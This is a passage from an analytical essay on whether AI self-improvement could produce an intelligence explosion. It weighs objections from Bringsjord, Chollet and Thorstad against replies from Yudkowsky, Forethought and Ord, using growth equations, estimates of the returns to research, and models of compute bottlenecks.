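Even optimists accept that there are such gaps. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he says that present models are less productive because they lack basic abilities to learn, and that it is naive to think a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. If research depends heavily on learning from one's own projects, models could become much better programmers without becoming better researchers.

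### An argument from computability

Selmer Bringsjord, one of the outright skeptics who replied to Chalmers, argued that the series could never reach superintelligence. As Chalmers reports the argument, Bringsjord ranks machines by what they could compute with unlimited time and memory. Ordinary computers are all at the level of the machines that Turing described in 1936. A hypothetical "super-Turing" machine could do things that none of them can, such as decide for every program whether it will halt. Bringsjord claims that machines at Turing's level can never create a super-Turing machine, and concludes that ordinary AI cannot lead to superintelligence. He also believes that people are above Turing's level, in which case ordinary AI could not even match us.

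Chalmers answers that a more intelligent machine need not be at a higher level of computability. If people are at Turing's level, then so are mice, apes and Einstein, and Bringsjord gives no reason to think that Einstein was close to the top of that level. This seems enough to defeat the main argument. Chalmers adds that the mathematics limits only what a computer can create from its own resources and digital inputs. If nature contains super-Turing processes, a computer could perhaps observe them and print instructions for a machine that uses them.

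Chalmers thinks there is little reason to believe the claim about people. If it were true, our brains would presumably owe their extra power to some natural process, and he sees no obvious reason why engineers could not use the same process in an artificial system.

### Minds and civilisations

A more serious problem with Good's step is that the word "people" can mean individuals or a group working together. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses any individual person, but thousands of engineers will design M₁, using chips, mathematics and software that many thousands of others produced. M₁ could be a better designer than every one of them and still be unable to match what they did together. It might then be unable to design even its own equal.

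Chollet made a similar objection in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He wrote that "it is civilization as a whole that will create superhuman AI", and that such an AI would be no more able than any one of us to develop an AI greater than itself. He argued that intelligence depends on its surroundings, since children who grow up without human culture do not develop human intelligence. He also argued that the achievements of people with exceptionally high IQs are not proportionally exceptional. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) draws a related distinction between intelligence, which belongs to an individual, and "techne", a more general problem-solving ability that can draw on tools and other artefacts.

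Yudkowsky answered Chollet almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by his institute, MIRI. He pointed out that civilisation had also spent centuries improving at Go, using books, teachers and records of old games, and that AlphaGo Zero surpassed human play in three days. A single system can therefore sometimes surpass the combined work of many people, and Chollet would have to explain why AI design is an exception. It may be one because research programmes take far longer to judge than games of Go.

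Yudkowsky's other example was a chess game in 1999 between Garry Kasparov and thousands of people, who discussed their moves in an online forum with help from four strong players. Kasparov won. Yudkowsky infers that people combine their abilities inefficiently because they can only communicate through slow and narrow channels such as speech. This is reasonable, but Kasparov had spent his life studying other people's games, so he too had the help of civilisation. AlphaGo Zero is the better example because it learned without human games.

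Yudkowsky answered the evidence from individuals by arguing that human brains are all very similar in size and design. The cleverest person's achievements therefore tell us little about what a very different mind could do, just as the cleverest chimpanzee's tell us little about whether people can reach the Moon. He argued that children depend on culture because they have nearly always had it, so there was no selection pressure for a brain that could develop without it. He added that an AI system could get much of its culture by reading. This last reply looks stronger now than in 2017, since language models start with more of civilisation's written knowledge than any person could read.

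Chollet also denied that one mind can be more intelligent than another in general. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no problem-solving method does better than chance on average over all possible problems. Yudkowsky's reply was that most of those problems have no pattern for anyone to find, while the real world is full of patterns. He illustrated this with a rule for predicting a coin of unknown bias. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the next toss a probability of

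(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

of landing heads. After 150 heads and 75 tails, this is 151/227, or about two-thirds. Someone who always says 73% will do slightly better if the coin's true figure is 73%, but very badly if it is 7%. The rule is therefore more general than the fixed guess. A person is more general still, because people can also notice when heads and tails alternate. The theorem does not rule out an ordering of this kind, so it does not prevent a designer from making a more general successor.

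Chollet makes a better argument in a clip from a later interview, AI Podcast's *François Chollet*. He accepts that recursive self-improvement is real, but says that it does not usually lead to an explosion because when one part of a system improves, another part becomes the bottleneck. *When Machines Improve Machines* contains a similar argument about companies. Intel's products improve its ability to design chips, but its percentage growth has slowed as the company has become larger. That growth also depends on customers and competitors, though, so it is a poor measure of how good Intel is at design.

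Yudkowsky accepts that progress depends on more than thinking. He imagines AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster, with access to computers but no new physical or biological experiments, and suggests that progress might be only fifty times faster. This is a guess, and it implies that 95% of the extra speed would be wasted. But if he is even roughly right, Chollet is wrong to say that our brains were never a significant bottleneck in AI design.

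M₁ also might not have to compete with civilisation alone, because its owners could run many copies of it. *Rebooting the singularity*, a paper by Tom Davidson of Forethought and a co-author, defends the possibility of an explosion against recent philosophical critics. In an online discussion of the paper, the co-author imagined copying Ava, a talented researcher at a leading AI company. The copies would start with the same ideas, but they could retrain and develop new ones. A company that hired more people instead would eventually have to settle for worse researchers than Ava.

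A critic in the same discussion agreed that the first few copies of Ava would each add about as much as she does, but expected the returns to fall after that, because a company staffed only by Avas would share her blind spots and lack the disagreements that help science progress. Copies of an AI system could differ more than the critic assumes, since developers could train them on different material, but the critic is probably right that a thousand near-identical researchers are worth less than a thousand different ones. The size of that gap matters a lot. If the value of the copies' work rises only with the square root of their number, 10,000 copies are worth as much as 100 individual researchers. That would still be a large research group, provided the copies were cheap to run.

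## Diminishing returns to research on AI

Running 10,000 copies of a good researcher would speed up AI research only if the copies still had useful things to discover. Thorstad argues that discoveries get harder to make in nearly every field and that AI is unlikely to be an exception. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting any fish back. Once the easy fish in the shallow water are caught, the same fisherman waits longer for each catch because the remaining fish are deeper and warier.

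In the 1950s, drug companies won US approval for more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they won approval for less than one. Rich countries spent over 60% more on agricultural research in 1991 than in 1971, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. The example closest to AI is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that maintaining this pace took about eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

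Thorstad thinks better researchers would still face diminishing returns, because the difficulty lies in the problems rather than in the researchers. He grants that AI systems would cope better with one cause of the decline, the growing amount researchers have to learn before they can contribute. But any sensible researcher makes the easy discoveries first, so the remaining ones are harder. Even a slow decline adds up over many generations of AI. If each generation needed only 10% more work than the last for the same percentage gain, the fiftieth would need over a hundred times as much work as the first.

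Some of the economic evidence is weaker than it looks. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reanalysed Bloom and colleagues' data for the whole American economy, where research effort grew by about 5.2% a year from 1948 to 2014 and productivity by only 1.4%. By the usual statistical standards, Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that the measured effort had no effect on productivity. If it had none, the slow growth would be poor evidence that ideas were getting harder to find. They think a similar criticism applies to the other fields Bloom's team examined. This is good reason to distrust the exact figures, but it is hard to believe that chip engineers' work had no effect on chips.

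### Straight lines and the choice of scale

Thorstad also argues that performance grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which covered chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved roughly in a straight line. If intelligence follows the same pattern, even exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

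Like Chalmers's percentage gains, however, these straight lines depend on the choice of scale. Chess and Go players measure strength with Elo ratings, in which every 400 points of lead multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten. A program that gains 50 points a year is improving linearly in Elo but exponentially in odds. Weather forecasters often count how many days ahead they can usefully predict. Small errors in the starting data grow roughly exponentially, so each extra day requires data more accurate by about the same factor. A linear gain in days therefore requires an exponential gain in accuracy.

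Erdil and colleagues discuss whether to use the raw number, its logarithm or its exponential, which is unclear for many series. For the chess program Stockfish, they convert Elo points into the equivalent increase in computing speed. A gain of 99 points is equivalent to doubling the speed, so a gain of 1,000 points is equivalent to a speed-up of about 1,090 times, but this does not mean that the program has become a thousand times more intelligent.

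To decide whether AI research could accelerate itself, we need to measure how much research a system can do. Efficiency is a reasonable measure. If a new algorithm lets an AI researcher run on half as much computing power, a company can run twice as many on the same chips. This partly answers a challenge from Thorstad, because a doubling of efficiency has a clear meaning and a clear effect on research. Thorstad points out that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. Anyone who thinks intelligence grows in proportion to hardware has to say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent in those fifty years, then explain in what sense this is true and why the proportionality thesis would hold for intelligence in that sense.

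However, more efficient AI systems are not necessarily more intelligent. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) says that models of this kind describe a "labour explosion". He regards them as something of a lower bound, because the AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent. Thorstad's straight lines are still relevant, since a thousand weak chess players do not add up to one strong player. If AI research needs better minds rather than more of them, growth in efficiency will overstate progress.

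### When more researchers outpace harder ideas

The semiconductor figures fit Thorstad's claim that ideas get harder to find, but they also show that progress can outpace the growing difficulty. Between 1971 and 2014, research effort grew eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. Each doubling of effort accompanied about five doublings of transistors. If machines had done all the research, and their number had grown in line with the transistor count, the industry would have had three million times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971, although it needed only eighteen times as many.

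People did most of the research, so that did not happen. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that chips helped to design better chips, but suggests that AI could contribute far more to its own next generation because it would take over a growing share of the tasks.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives a simple example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of AI software, so that the same chips can run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the second takes six papers, which keep two researchers busy for three months, and the third takes 18, which keep four researchers busy for four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. If each doubling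 instead takes only one and a half times as many papers, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.125 months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into eight months.

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. The outcome depends on whether the work needed for each doubling grows faster or slower than the workforce.

The economist Charles Jones published the standard equation for this in 1995:

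dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, which here means the efficiency of AI software, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, measures how well researchers work in parallel. Doubling the number of researchers doubles progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if λ is 0.5, because researchers duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating.

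The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a team of fixed size improves the technology by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, it adds the same amount every year, so the percentage falls. If β is greater than 1, the amount added each year also shrinks.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. The amount of research labour is then L = C·A, where C is the computing power available for research and A is how much labour each unit of it supports. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

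dA/dt = δ·(C·A)^λ·A^(1−β) = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β).

If computing power stays fixed, δ·C^λ is a constant, k. The equation becomes dA/dt = k·A^p, with a growth exponent of

p = 1 + λ − β.

Percentage growth speeds up if p is greater than 1, which happens when λ is greater than β, and slows down if λ is less than β. The fishing argument shows only that β is greater than zero. To rule out accelerating growth, a skeptic has to show that β is at least as large as λ.

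Papers on this subject often use r, but not always for the same quantity. Ord uses it for the growth exponent p, while Erdil and colleagues use it for the ratio λ/β, which economists call the returns to research. Both quantities equal 1 at the boundary between slowing and accelerating growth, so they are easy to confuse, but elsewhere they differ. For example, if λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, then λ/β is 2 and p is 1.25.

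Something similar may have happened before. As Ord recounts, the economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that over the last million years, population grew faster when it was larger. In his model, more people produced more ideas, and better technology could support more people. The acceleration ended in the twentieth century, when richer people began to have fewer children. But an AI company with enough chips would presumably run as many copies of its best researcher as it could afford.

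### How much difference the exponent makes

When dA/dt = k·A^p, each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. At p = 0.8, this factor is 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so each doubling takes 15% longer. At p = 1.2, it is about 0.87, so each takes 13% less time. The total time for infinitely many doublings is then

1 + 0.87 + 0.87² + 0.87³ + … ≈ 7.7

times the length of the first. If the first doubling takes a month, the totals are:

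| Growth exponent p | 10 doublings (about a thousandfold) | 20 doublings (about a millionfold) | 30 doublings (about a billionfold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20 months | 8.4 years | 35 years |
| 1.0 | 10 months | 20 months | 30 months |
| 1.2 | 5.8 months | 7.2 months | 7.6 months |

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects the infinite growth in the bottom row, and he thinks some limit absent from the model would prevent it.

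The top row is a problem for skeptics too, because software there becomes a thousand times more efficient in under two years even though progress slows with every step. Forethought gives a similar example in which λ/β is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, for a total gain of about thirtyfold in less than a year. Diminishing returns could therefore prevent an explosion in the mathematical sense but still allow a very large and rapid change.

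It would also be hard to tell early on which row we were in. If the first doubling took 30 days, the second would take about 26 days at p = 1.2 and 34 or 35 days at p = 0.8, and an ordinary error in measuring efficiency could hide the difference. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) makes the related criticism that the equation contains no randomness, so we cannot use it to estimate how uncertain the date of an explosion is, or how soon an observer could distinguish acceleration from steady exponential growth.

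### The evidence from human evolution

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky looked for evidence about returns in the evolution of human intelligence. Natural selection did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it took to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He inferred that improvements to the brain did not become steeply harder to find. Our ancestors also could not use their better brains to redesign those brains, whereas an AI system could use its improved abilities to design a better successor.

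How much this helps the case for an explosion again depends on the scale. Typical brain volumes were very roughly 450 cubic centimetres in *Australopithecus*, 900 in *Homo erectus* and 1,350 in modern people, which are equal steps over periods of fairly similar length. If selection was a constant effort, this means that β is 1 in Jones's equation. Adding feedback then gives p = λ, which is at most 1, so growth would be exponential at best. If the steps were equal percentages instead, β would be 0, p would be 1 + λ, and growth would be explosive. Brain volume is a crude measure, and Yudkowsky could reasonably say that the step to modern people was worth far more than the change in volume suggests, but nobody has a better scale on which to check this.

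Selection for intelligence may not have been constant either. If living in larger groups made intelligence more useful, selection would have become stronger, and steady progress would be consistent with falling returns. Robin Hanson, who debated these questions with Yudkowsky at length, attributes much of human success to culture. In his view, people pulled ahead once they could copy one another's innovations, so their achievements are a poor measure of how much their brains improved.

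The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected in 2018 that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology. That may be why a fairly small change in the brain had dramatic effects once our ancestors began to benefit from that ability. AI developers have been trying to make useful systems, so they are less likely to have missed a large, easy gain. The evolutionary evidence still counts against the idea that returns collapse just below the human level, but it is too imprecise to show whether λ is greater than β.

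### Estimates for software

Computer programs offer more direct evidence. If efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, then λ/β is the first rate divided by the second. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes what people usually infer from this, which is that if algorithms have improved faster than research effort has grown, returns are high enough for an explosion once AI systems do the research.

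Erdil and colleagues call this the naive method and show that it can give badly wrong results. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests its developers ran each day grew by 23%, which gives a ratio of about 2.4. A statistical model fitted to the detailed record, including a sudden jump in 2020 when the program began to use a neural network, gives only 0.83. For each of four other kinds of software, the team had only one overall rate of improvement. They used that rate to narrow a very wide initial range of possible values, and measured effort by the number of people publishing in the field.

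| Software | Period | Time for efficiency to double | Estimate of λ/β | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 2013–2024 | about 1 to 1.5 years | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Solvers for logical formulas | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
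| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

The ranges in the last four rows are 90% intervals. Only the range for solvers of logical formulas lies wholly above 1, and those programs have little to do with present AI. Computer vision is probably the most relevant row. Its returns are more likely than not above 1, but the evidence is one growth rate and a count of authors. The separate estimate of λ for vision is 1.4, with a range from 0.3 to 6.0. A λ above 1 would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, which Jones's theory does not allow.

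Counting authors may also be the wrong way to measure effort. A narrow count, such as the people working on the best systems, can grow much faster than a broad one because it starts from a smaller number. For the same amount of progress, faster growth in measured effort leads to a lower estimate of returns. Counting people also leaves out the growing computing power used for experiments. If much of the progress came from that power, the estimates give the researchers too much credit. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* accepts that the basic model is simple enough but finds that problems arise when people apply it to real data.

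Forethought starts from much the same figures and adjusts them. The vision estimate covers only the efficiency of training, but developers can combine better training with other improvements, such as better prompts or methods that make a finished model run faster. Forethought thinks this might increase the returns by up to a factor of two. Software research also gives models new abilities, which might double the returns again. Forethought also makes a rough estimate of 4 for algorithms in general, by comparing median efficiency gains of 28% a year with growth of about 7% a year in the number of programmers and computer science graduates. Its best guess is between 1 and 4.

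Forethought then lowers this to between 0.5 and 2 if the supply of hardware stops growing. The adjustments are plausible, but they are judgements rather than measurements, and they are large enough to make the difference between a fizzle and an explosion. It seems nobody knows whether the true figure is above or below 1. Forethought considers an explosion at least "decently likely" but is not confident either way.

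Other feedback loops may help the software loop reach the threshold. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several kinds of research that reinforce one another, and an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation fitted to trends in AI, fully automating software research and automating 5% of other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

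A simplified calculation shows how even a little automation outside software research could matter. Suppose the returns to software research are 0.8, just below the 1 needed for an explosion, and the returns to chip research are 5. The second figure is Forethought's estimate for graphics chips from 2006 to 2022, though it warns that this may be too high. If AI does 5% of the work in chip research, that adds 0.05 × 5 = 0.25, which brings the total to 1.05, just over the threshold. The calculation leaves out the time needed to make the chips, but it shows that a skeptic who relies on diminishing returns cannot consider software alone unless hardware stays fixed.

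### How fast algorithms improve

Estimates of returns depend heavily on the rate of progress used to calculate them, and measurements of that rate vary widely. Forethought collected the measurements available in early 2025. The computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, according to OpenAI. For translation it halved every four to six months, and for the video game Dota every 25 days, though these analyses were rougher and covered shorter periods. For language models, Epoch AI's researchers estimated that it halved every eight months, with a range of five to 14 months.

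The price of running a language model of a given quality has fallen faster, halving about every 3.6 months since late 2021. That drop reflects cheaper hardware and lower profit margins as well as better software. Forethought chooses a value between the two figures for language models, estimating that efficiency doubles about every six months. Algorithms outside AI give less reason for optimism. A survey of many kinds found that nearly half had barely improved over several decades, at least on large problems.

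Disagreements of this size can determine whether the estimated returns are high enough for an intelligence explosion. Erdil and colleagues used a doubling time of nine months for computer vision, which by the naive method gives returns of 1.45. If they had used OpenAI's 16 months and the same growth in the number of authors, the result would have been about 0.8, which is too low for an explosion. Both doubling times could be right, since they cover different years.

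Researchers also dispute how much of the progress depends on scale. In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT examined an estimate that training efficiency had improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They tested some of the main innovations on small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain, or less than a hundredfold after adding others from the research literature. Much of the rest came from replacing an older type of network, the LSTM, with the transformer, whose advantage grows as developers use more computing power.

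Suppose, for illustration, that research effort doubled every 18 months over those 11 years, or a little over seven times. A 22,000-fold gain is about 14 doublings, which implies returns of about 2. A hundredfold gain is fewer than seven doublings, which implies returns of about 0.9. So the case for an explosion looks much weaker if we count only the improvements that worked at every scale.

But that count is probably too strict. If researchers in 2012 had already had the computers of 2023, they would have got the transformer's full advantage as soon as they invented it. A company with a large but fixed supply of chips can still use gains that depend on scale. It is less clear whether researchers would keep finding such gains without ever larger computers on which to try their ideas. Forethought raises the possibility that each increase in computing power gave researchers a new set of easy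 discoveries, because nobody had yet designed algorithms for computers of that size. In that case, returns would fall faster than they have in the past once the hardware stopped growing.

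## Compute, experiments and the time each generation takes

A company with 10,000 copies of its best researcher would still have to try out their ideas. In AI research, that means training and testing networks, which takes chips and time. More thinking does not directly provide either. A skeptic can therefore accept that AI systems will do all the thinking in AI research, and that good ideas will stay plentiful, but still expect experiments to hold progress back.

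### Speeding up part of the work

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a computation helps only as much as that part's share of the total time allows. If a fraction f of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

Suppose a ten-week research project consists of nine weeks of thinking, programming and analysis and one week of training runs. If AI systems do the nine weeks' work ten times faster, the project takes 1.9 weeks, so it is about 5.3 times faster overall. If they do that work instantly, the project still takes a week, so it is ten times faster. Better thinking can then speed it up further only by shortening the training runs.

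Amdahl's law limits the speed of progress but not how far it can go. If training runs take 10% of research time and cannot be sped up, the maximum speed-up is tenfold, which would still fit ten years of research into one. If they took 1%, the maximum would be a hundredfold.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2018) gives the economic form of the argument. It builds on the economist William Baumol's observation that farming and manufacturing shrank as a share of the economy as they became more productive, so overall growth came to depend on sectors that were essential but hard to improve. In the paper's model, research also consists of many essential tasks, some automated and the rest done by people. As machines become more plentiful, the number of people increasingly determines how much research gets done. Automating one more batch of tasks then boosts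 research, but doesn't change its long-run growth rate if ideas are getting harder to find.

If people automate 10% of the remaining tasks every year, 35% are left after ten years and about half a percent after fifty, so the same researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. This can sustain steady exponential growth without adding researchers, but it is not an explosion. However, Aghion and colleagues find that output becomes infinite in a finite time if machines take over every task.

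The last few tasks to be automated therefore matter a great deal in this model. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* uses the model to argue that automating most tasks has very different effects from automating all of them. Jones, in *AI and Our Economic Future*, thinks AI may well speed up economic growth but expects "weak links" to slow the acceleration. He notes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* replies that a model of this type may spread innovation evenly across all tasks, whereas companies would have strong reasons to aim it at the bottlenecks. That seems right, but targeting a bottleneck helps only if innovation can improve it.

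### Whether thinking can replace experiments

In a fully automated laboratory, the scarce input would probably be computing power, or "compute", rather than people. How much this matters depends on how easily research labour can replace compute, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, companies that minimise their costs will use σ% more compute per researcher. When σ is zero, every researcher needs a fixed amount of compute whatever its price, and the larger σ is, the more easily companies can replace one with the other.

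The usual formula for research effort, F, is

F = [γ·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where K is research compute, L is research labour and γ is the weight on compute. (At σ = 1 exactly, the formula becomes K^γ·L^(1−γ).)

If σ is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, and enough labour can raise research effort to any level with fixed compute. They are complements if σ is below 1, and fixed compute then limits effort. With equal weights and equal starting amounts, unlimited labour can raise effort by a factor of at most 2^(σ/(1−σ)). This factor is 2 when σ is 0.5, about 5 when it is 0.7, 16 when it is 0.8 and 512 when it is 0.9. So even if compute limits research effort, research could still go hundreds of times faster when σ is near 0.9.

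*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a similar ceiling for research in which people remain the bottleneck. If AI systems with unlimited compute do a fraction α of the tasks, total research capacity is at most

1 / (1−α)^(1/(1−σ))

times what the people could achieve alone. Here σ measures how well extra work on one task can make up for too little on another. If AI does nine-tenths of the tasks and σ is zero, the maximum is ten, as in Amdahl's law. If σ is 0.5, the maximum is a hundred.

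Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider a case in which AI systems can do all the research and the stock of chips is fixed. The outcome depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires only that a growing workforce outpace the rising difficulty of finding ideas. If σ is below 1, the fixed stock of chips puts a ceiling on research effort, so growth explodes only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. They consider this implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion.

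They then estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The 27 yearly observations give a σ of 2.58, so compute and labour look like good substitutes.

Their second model replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though compute became cheaper. The estimate of σ falls to −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

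Neither estimate is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on one report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the second estimate, which depends on the ratio of research compute to training compute, because it holds that ratio constant. The first estimate fell to 0.89, just below the threshold, when they calculated the price of compute differently, though the margin of error includes values above 1. With equal weights, a σ of 0.89 would still allow research to go about 300 times faster.

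### Getting more from each experiment

Researchers at Epoch AI have suggested using the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing, about 0.7, as an estimate for AI research. They thought this was low enough to end a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that the figure is too low for AI research. Economists estimate such elasticities from cases where labour per unit of capital varies by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply it many thousands of times. Their data also show the effect of having more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would go six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best one at the company.

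Better researchers can also get more out of each experiment. They can choose more carefully which ideas to test, try them first on small networks, and stop a run as soon as it is clearly failing. A washing-machine factory has no real equivalent of testing an idea on a smaller scale. Researchers need compute mainly to run experiments, and better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a new algorithm halves the computing power needed to train a network of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on networks of that ability. The number of experiments therefore rises during a software explosion even if the number of chips does not.

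Skeptics can answer that the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest models. If each of these takes 1% of a laboratory's compute, the laboratory can run only a hundred at a time. More efficient algorithms make each experiment more advanced but do not increase that number.

Davidson replies that researchers may be able to learn what they need from ever smaller experiments. He adds that the number of possible experiments near the frontier has fallen sharply over the past ten years, because training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. If σ were zero, progress would have fallen along with the number of experiments, so this is good evidence that σ is above zero. It is weaker evidence about progress with a fixed stock of chips, because total compute grew enormously over the same period. Small experiments can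 also mislead researchers, who would have underestimated the transformer if they had tested it only on small networks.

AI systems that do research also need chips to run on. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the compute for running these AI researchers, doing their experiments and training new models as three separate possible bottlenecks. If a company has a fixed stock of chips, running more AI researchers leaves less compute for testing their ideas, until the company finds a more efficient way to do either.

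Forethought concludes that σ for AI research is probably between about 0.83 and 1. At the lower end, research could go at most about 30 times faster than today. Within this range, limited compute would make little difference early in an explosion but could stop it later. Davidson puts the chance of a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year, without new hardware, at 10 to 40%. He bases this range on his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers about what abundant thinking could achieve, not on measurement. He also considers it viable for a skeptic to argue that the maximum speed is low.

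### Faster than exponential without reaching infinity

Even an explosion that no bottleneck stopped could take more than one form. The equation in the last section, dA/dt = k·A^p, gives exponential growth when p is 1 and reaches infinity by a fixed date when p is greater than 1. Ord shows that this sharp division comes from the choice of equation. Suppose instead that dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any function that stays positive. A small rise of dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time needed to get from the starting level A₀ to infinity is

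∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞.

If this total is finite, A passes every finite level before a certain date, where its graph has a vertical asymptote. For example, if f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, the total is one unit of time. If f(A) = A, which gives exponential growth, the total is infinite.

The function f(A) = A·log A lies in between. The proportional growth rate of A is then log A, which keeps rising, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. But the integral is still infinite, so A never reaches infinity at any date. The reason is that the logarithm of A grows at a rate equal to itself:

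d(log A)/dt = (1/A)·(A·log A) = log A.

So log A grows exponentially, and A grows as the exponential of an exponential. If log A doubles every year, A might go from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, 100 million and 10¹⁶. A soon becomes enormous, but it is always finite. Aghion and colleagues had drawn the same distinction for economic growth, between "Type I" explosions, in which growth rates rise without limit but stay finite at any moment, and "Type II" explosions, which reach infinity.

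AI research might follow such an equation if A were the number of AI researchers and each contributed in proportion to log A because they learned a little from one another's work. Ray Kurzweil preferred this form in 2003 because he could not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. But Ord acknowledges that few functions fall between those that give exponential growth and those that give a vertical asymptote. Raising the logarithm to the power 1.01 brings back the asymptote, and a slight tendency for ideas to get harder to find could slow growth to below exponential.

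### Why generation time has to fall towards zero

A stronger reason to doubt the vertical asymptote is that these equations treat improvement as continuous, while in practice a successor cannot help with research until someone has built it. Ord therefore models AI progress as a series of separate steps and looks at the generation time, the time each trip around the feedback loop takes.

As in the speed explosion, a minimum time for each cycle allows only finitely many generations before any given date, so A is still finite on that date, however large the gains are. To reach infinity, AI would have to go through infinitely many generations in a finite time. Ord shows that there is a vertical asymptote exactly when two conditions hold:

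- the generation times add up to a finite total, T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … < ∞;
- the gains add up without limit.

Two extreme cases show how much the first condition matters. If the nth generation takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A, there is no vertical asymptote despite the huge gains, because the total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit. If the nth generation instead takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A, then A reaches infinity in a finite time, because the generation times have a finite total and the gains do not.

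A more realistic example has every generation double A, with the first taking six months. In the table, A starts at 1.

| Time since the start | Every generation takes 6 months | Each takes 20% less time than the last | 20% less each time, but never under a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 24 months | 16 | 128 | 128 |
| 30 months | 32 | infinite | 8,192 |
| 36 months | 64 | – | 524,288 |

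In the third column, the generation times add up to 6/(1 − 0.8) = 30 months. In the last column, the generation time reaches its floor after nine generations, or about 26 months, and A then doubles every month. The floor turns an infinite explosion into exponential growth, but A still ends up about 8,000 times as high as with a fixed generation time of six months. Showing that there must be a floor therefore does little for the skeptic's case unless the floor is high.

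The minimum time each generation takes depends on which improvements matter. Ord notes that an AI system might redesign the software around a model in seconds, whereas a better method of initial training takes months and replacing the current chip-printing technology could take decades. The fast improvements cannot do much by themselves, because repeatedly rewriting the software around an unchanged model will probably soon stop helping. AI systems could shorten the training runs and tests needed for the slower improvements, but each kind is likely to need some minimum time.

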